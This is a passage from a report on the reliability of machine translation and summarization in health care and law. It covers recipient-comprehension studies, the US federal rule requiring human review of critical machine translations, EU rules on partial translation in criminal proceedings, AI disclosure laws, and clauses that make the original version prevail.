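Another way to check a translation is to ask the person who received it what it means. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) tried this with spoken messages in *OUVIA*. 174 English speakers recorded requests about health care or everyday matters, and one of four systems translated each request into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered up to ten questions about the message using only the translation. A bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation from 0 to 100.

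The senders, who couldn't read the translation, rated their satisfaction with it, their trust in it and their willingness to use it. Before they saw any results, their ratings averaged between 3.7 and 4.1 out of 5, depending on the group of speakers. After they saw the recipient's answers and the bilingual person's score, ratings fell by 0.19 for white Americans, 0.20 for Black Americans and 0.40 for Hindi speakers. The Hindi speakers had received the worst translations, so the feedback moved their ratings in the right direction.

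The senders' final ratings correlated most strongly with the share of questions the recipient answered correctly (0.63, compared with 0.56 for the bilingual person's score and 0.49 for the best automatic score). A rating of 4 corresponded to about 91% correct answers. But the senders had seen the answers before giving their final ratings, so the correlation partly reflects what persuaded them. They had also seen the bilingual person's score, which persuaded them less. Specific answers may be easier to interpret than a number out of 100.

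Ninety-one percent is also a poor threshold for a prescription, because the one wrong answer might be about the maximum dose. A clinic would do better to require a correct answer to every critical question.

Researchers have done much less to help recipients themselves. Ayvazyan and colleagues asked readers what they would do in an earthquake but showed them no check beside the translation. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study with Bengali and Sylheti speakers in London. The participants were healthy volunteers who imagined that a friend or relative had myeloma, a blood cancer. Each read a Bengali booklet about the treatment, translated either by a professional or by Google Translate.

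The machine version had 11 errors serious enough to change the meaning, and the professional version had 1. In one of them, the English listed killing as many myeloma cells as possible as something the medicine would help do, but the Bengali read as an instruction for the patient to kill them. Yet only 16% of those with the machine translation and 15% of those with the professional one knew that the treatment aimed to extend life and not to cure. This doesn't show that the errors were harmless, because so few people understood this from the professional translation that a worse one couldn't have lowered the number much.

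One to two weeks later, 91 of the volunteers took part in a simulated consent meeting with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Some had the usual English form, and others had one with a professional Bengali translation between the English lines. Of those with the bilingual form, 60.0% understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 34.8% of those with the English-only form.

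The bilingual form keeps the source wording, so the doctor and the patient can point to the same line. But the study can't show how much this mattered, because the other group had no Bengali form. A purely Bengali form might have worked as well. A professional also translated the form, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the translation.

There seems to be no published trial in which patients saw a flag or check on a machine translation and then acted on it. The aids Ki and colleagues tested would need changes before such a trial. A reader who knows only Spanish could read the highlighted words, but would need the explanation in Spanish and couldn't use a backtranslation into English.

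### Small words that nobody has tested

None of these experiments was designed to test whether readers notice a lost hedge or a changed duty. Ki and colleagues' ten bad translations included six altered meanings, two omissions, one harmful addition and one changed intensifier (a word like "very"). The intensifier is the closest to a hedge, but one example can't support a conclusion. Mehandru and colleagues used real Google Translate errors but did not group them by type. Their sentences included a warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, and only 31% of the backtranslation group and 23% of the label group made the correct decision about it. Their published results don't show whether the translation had changed the warning itself.

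Backtranslation should expose some of these errors. The German version of the hospital note, which turned "must not" into "muss nicht", should come back as "You do not have to take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours." A doctor who reads that carefully will see the problem, but one who skims it may approve it because the number and period are right and the sentence contains a "not".

Question tables could direct attention to easily missed words. One user of Ki and colleagues' tables wrote that there were "small but seriously important words I missed". But the colors could also mislead. If the software treats "must not be used" and "must be used" as similar enough to color orange, readers will have less reason to look at them than if there were no color.

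For safety-critical text, a table could include a question for every prohibition, dose and exception in the source, such as "Is the patient allowed to take a fifth tablet within 24 hours?" The doctor, who can read the English, could approve the questions before the software translates anything. Each answer would be yes or no, which is harder to overlook than a missing "not".

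## Legal duties to review or label machine output

In the United States, the federal health regulation 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) requires a qualified human translator to review certain machine translations, so a doctor who can't read a Chinese translation may be legally required to have someone else check it. The regulation implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs, including on the basis of national origin. About 28.5 million people in the country had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026).

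### Three triggers for human review

The rule applies if a translation meets any one of three conditions, which the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out. The examples here are invented:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access | A letter that ends someone's Medicaid coverage |
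| Accuracy is essential | "No more than 4 tablets in 24 hours" |
| The source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language | A consent form for heart surgery |

Meeting one condition is enough to require review, so nearly every discharge note needs it. Even a simple instruction like "Come at 9 on Tuesday and don't eat after midnight" probably needs review, because a patient who has eaten may lose their surgery slot.

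The rule binds the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act, and any health program that receives federal money. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, list hospitals, doctors' offices, nursing homes, insurers and state Medicaid agencies as examples, and conclude that the rule covers virtually the whole health care system. It doesn't cover a patient who pastes an English discharge note into a translation app at home.

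The rule also covers only translation. If a hospital's software rewrites an English note in plainer English and drops the pulse exception, the rule doesn't require anyone to check. If the software first summarizes the note and then translates the summary, a translator has to review the result, but the rule doesn't specify whether to compare it with the original note or the summary, and a translator who sees only the summary can't find an exception that was left out of it.

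### What the health department's letter adds

In December 2024, HHS explained its reading of the rule in a letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. Under this reading, a paramedic with no interpreter available in an emergency may use machine translation at once, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. For texts that don't need review, HHS says patients "should be warned" that the translation may contain errors.

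That warning is only a recommendation, because the letter isn't binding, and it covers the texts where a warning matters least. It would apply to a leaflet about parking but not to an emergency, when a patient may have to decide on treatment from a translation that nobody has checked.

The letter makes a logical slip when it describes the texts that don't need review. If A, B and C are the three conditions, the rule amounts to:

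- Review required: A or B or C
- Review not required: not A and not B and not C

The letter joins the three negatives with "or", so read literally, it would exempt "Take 4 tablets a day" because the sentence isn't technical, even though accuracy is essential. HHS can't have meant this, and the regulation overrides the letter. But a model that summarizes the letter accurately could repeat the mistake.

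*HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary of the letter by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, applies "as soon as practicable" to the review of critical documents in general, whereas the letter allows a delay only in emergencies. A clinic manager who relied on the summary might hand out machine-translated dose instructions on Friday and wait until Monday to send them to a translator for review. The summary also gives the compliance deadline as June 5, 2025 in one place and July 5 in another, while the letter gives July 5.

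### Is the rule still in force?

The review requirement was still in the regulations on July 20, 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the same 2024 rule in October 2025, but only those that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force.

It is harder to tell how strictly HHS enforces the requirement. Its Office for Civil Rights judges cases individually and must give substantial weight to the importance of the communication. In September 2026, HHS announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department (HHS, 2026). The office is therefore still pursuing communication failures, but that case was about disability, so it is weak evidence of how the office treats unreviewed translations.

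Federal policy has meanwhile become much less supportive of languages other than English. In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. Youdelman and de Kervor, who write for an advocacy group, argue that the order changes nothing for hospitals, because it applies only to federal agencies and doesn't require even those agencies to stop translating. Their reading of the order seems right, but later measures go further.

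The Justice Department's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) encouraged agencies to decide which services to offer only in English and to use AI where they still need translations, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The department also announced that it was withdrawing its guidance to recipients of federal funds on people with limited English proficiency. In November 2026 it issued new guidance that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English", according to a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026).

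None of this repeals the review rule, so if an HHS program follows the advice to use AI, a translator must still review any translation that meets one of the three conditions. The more likely effect is that agencies will translate less, and the rule doesn't help when text is left untranslated.

In July 2026, HHS made a change that could matter more to hospitals by ending liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law against discrimination in federally funded programs. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. A hospital that hands out bad Somali translations rarely means to discriminate, so such cases are now much harder to bring under Title VI. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only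 to Title VI.

A hospital can violate the review rule without intending to discriminate, because compliance depends on whether a translator reviewed the text. But Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital under investigation might argue that HHS had no power to require review where nobody intended to discriminate. It is uncertain how a court would rule.

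### Reviewing by type of text

Whether a model should flag a sentence depends partly on how likely a loss is, but the health rule applies regardless of that likelihood. A discharge note needs review even if the software rates every word as almost certainly correct, because of the harm a mistake could cause.

Requiring a translator to review machine output makes sense while software is poor at detecting the information it has lost. Compliance is also easy to check, because an investigator can ask which translator reviewed a document without evaluating any software. And the work goes to someone who can repair a faulty sentence, which a patient usually can't do.

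The rule leads to a lot of unnecessary review because it treats all languages alike, although AI translations of discharge instructions had serious errors far more often in Somali than in Spanish. At those error rates, about three quarters of the Spanish reviews would find nothing serious, while the Somali translator would have to correct almost every document. A hospital with good error estimates for each language could at least have the riskiest documents reviewed first.

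Required review also causes delays. A patient who leaves the hospital at 2 a.m. may get only the English sheet because no translator is available. The hospital would have avoided using an unreviewed translation, but perhaps broken its more general duty to provide meaningful access.

The rule doesn't require the hospital to tell patients anything, which spares them a notice that most couldn't act on. But patients can't tell when the hospital has skipped the review, because reviewed and unreviewed translations look the same. Adding the reviewer's name and the date to reviewed translations would fix this and would take almost no effort. Pharmacists would also know whom to call about a strange sentence.

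A model built into a hospital's records system could apply the three conditions fairly easily, since recognizing a dose or a consent form is much easier than detecting its own errors. It could hold those texts for a translator and release the rest. The same model in a phone app has no translator to send them to, so it may only be able to flag them.

### When European courts may use a summary

Directive 2010/64/EU, on criminal proceedings, is a rare law that sets conditions for leaving material out of a translation. It gives suspects and defendants who don't understand the language of the case a right to interpretation and to written translations of essential documents. Biel cites it as an example of how translation safeguards the right to a fair trial. EU countries had until October 27, 2013 to put it into national law.

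Under Article 3, three kinds of document are always essential: decisions that deprive a person of liberty, charges or indictments, and judgments. The authorities decide case by case whether any other document is essential, and the suspect or their lawyer can ask them to include more.

The directive then allows two ways of providing less than a full written translation:

- **Partial translation.** The authorities may omit passages that the person doesn't need in order to know the case against them.
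- **Oral translation or summary.** As an exception, someone may translate or summarize an essential document aloud, provided this doesn't prejudice the fairness of the proceedings.

Which omissions are permitted depends on what the defendant needs the document for. In a theft case, a translator could probably skip two pages on how the police stored the stolen bicycle. If the defense is that the police mixed up two bicycles, those pages are essential. A summarizer without information about the defense would have no good way to determine whether to keep them.

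The directive also has safeguards that AI summaries usually lack. Article 7 requires the authorities to record when they use an oral summary, so a lawyer or a higher court can later see that the defendant never had the full text. Defendants can challenge a refusal to translate and complain if the quality is too poor for a fair trial. Any waiver of the right to a written translation must be voluntary and unequivocal, and the defendant must first have had legal advice or otherwise know the consequences.

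In *Sleutjes* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German penalty order against a Dutch driver. The authorities had translated only the instructions for objecting to the order, which are of limited use to someone who can't read the order itself. The court held that the order was an essential document, so the driver was entitled to a written translation of it.

A defendant who hears only a summary doesn't know what is missing, which weakens the right to complain. A defense lawyer who reads the full file can make up for this. A patient with a summarized discharge note has no equivalent of that lawyer, but a hospital could copy the recording rule by noting in the patient's file that they received a summary and which sections it left out.

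### Laws that require an AI notice

Most disclosure laws require a notice that AI produced a text, but readers can't tell from that notice whether the text lost information in translation or compression.

The EU's AI Act contains its main transparency duties in Article 50, which the Act as adopted in 2024 applied from August 2, 2026. Three of them could affect translations and summaries:

| Duty | Main limit | Likely effect |
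|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Doesn't apply if this is obvious | Covers a chatbot that explains a lease, but not a printed translation |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | Exempts systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning | A reader wouldn't see the mark, and a translator may be exempt |
| Disclose that AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Exempts text that a person has reviewed, if someone takes editorial responsibility | Could cover a flood warning that an agency translates and publishes without review |

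The exemption in the second row fits this problem badly. A developer could reasonably argue that a translation system keeps the meaning of its input, so its output needs no mark. When the system drops a "not", it changes the meaning, but the developer doesn't know when this happens. The third duty also doesn't cover a discharge note for one patient, because the hospital doesn't publish it.

Since January 1, 2025, California's AB 3030 has applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. They must disclose the use of AI in each message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

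AB 3030 doesn't mention translation. If a doctor writes a note in English and a language model translates it into Chinese, the model generated the words the patient reads, so the law arguably applies. The doctor can't claim the exemption by reviewing only the English. A translator's review might not count either, because a translator usually isn't a health care provider. On that reading, a translation could satisfy the federal review rule and still need California's notice. The instructions for reaching a human are the more useful part of that notice, since they give the patient something to do.

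US medical-device rules probably don't require a notice for ordinary translation. They cover software intended for purposes such as diagnosis and treatment. FDA's policy on device software lists translations of medical terms among its examples of reference material that isn't a device. The rules probably don't cover a program that translates a finished note either, though they might cover one that also recommended a dose change.

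Under Article 16 of the EU's medical device law, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, an importer or distributor that translates the instructions for a device already on the market must have procedures to keep the translation accurate and up to date. It must also state that it did the translation, and give its name and address, on the device, its packaging or an accompanying document, so that users can see who translated the instructions.

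None of these laws requires anyone to tell readers that a particular sentence may have lost a hedge, duty or exception. A hospital or company could comply with all of them and still hand over a translation, correctly labeled as AI-written, that makes a banned action optional.

### When the original prevails

Many translated contracts and official notices state that the original version prevails if the two differ. Such a clause is useful between two companies with lawyers, because two language versions of a long contract will almost certainly differ somewhere and the clause settles in advance which one counts. Treaties need a similar rule. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, versions that the parties have authenticated in different languages are equally authoritative unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one prevails.

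A clause that makes the original text prevail over a translation mainly protects whoever wrote the original and can read it. Suppose an English lease requires 60 days' notice and an AI translation into Vietnamese says 30. If the English prevails, a tenant who follows the translation and gives 30 days' notice owes another month's rent. The landlord chose the translation software but doesn't pay for its mistake. The Weather Service's disclaimer that its English text is the authorized version similarly puts the risk on people who rely on the translation.

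Some laws limit the effect of stating that the English version prevails. Section 1632 of California's Civil Code covers many consumer contracts, including some leases, that a business negotiates mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean. The business must provide a translation before the customer signs. The signed English version generally still determines the parties' rights, but if the translation's material terms were substantially different, the customer can use it to show that no contract was formed. If the business never provided a translation, the customer may cancel the contract. Both remedies give the business a reason to get the translation right, which a statement that the English prevails does not do on its own.
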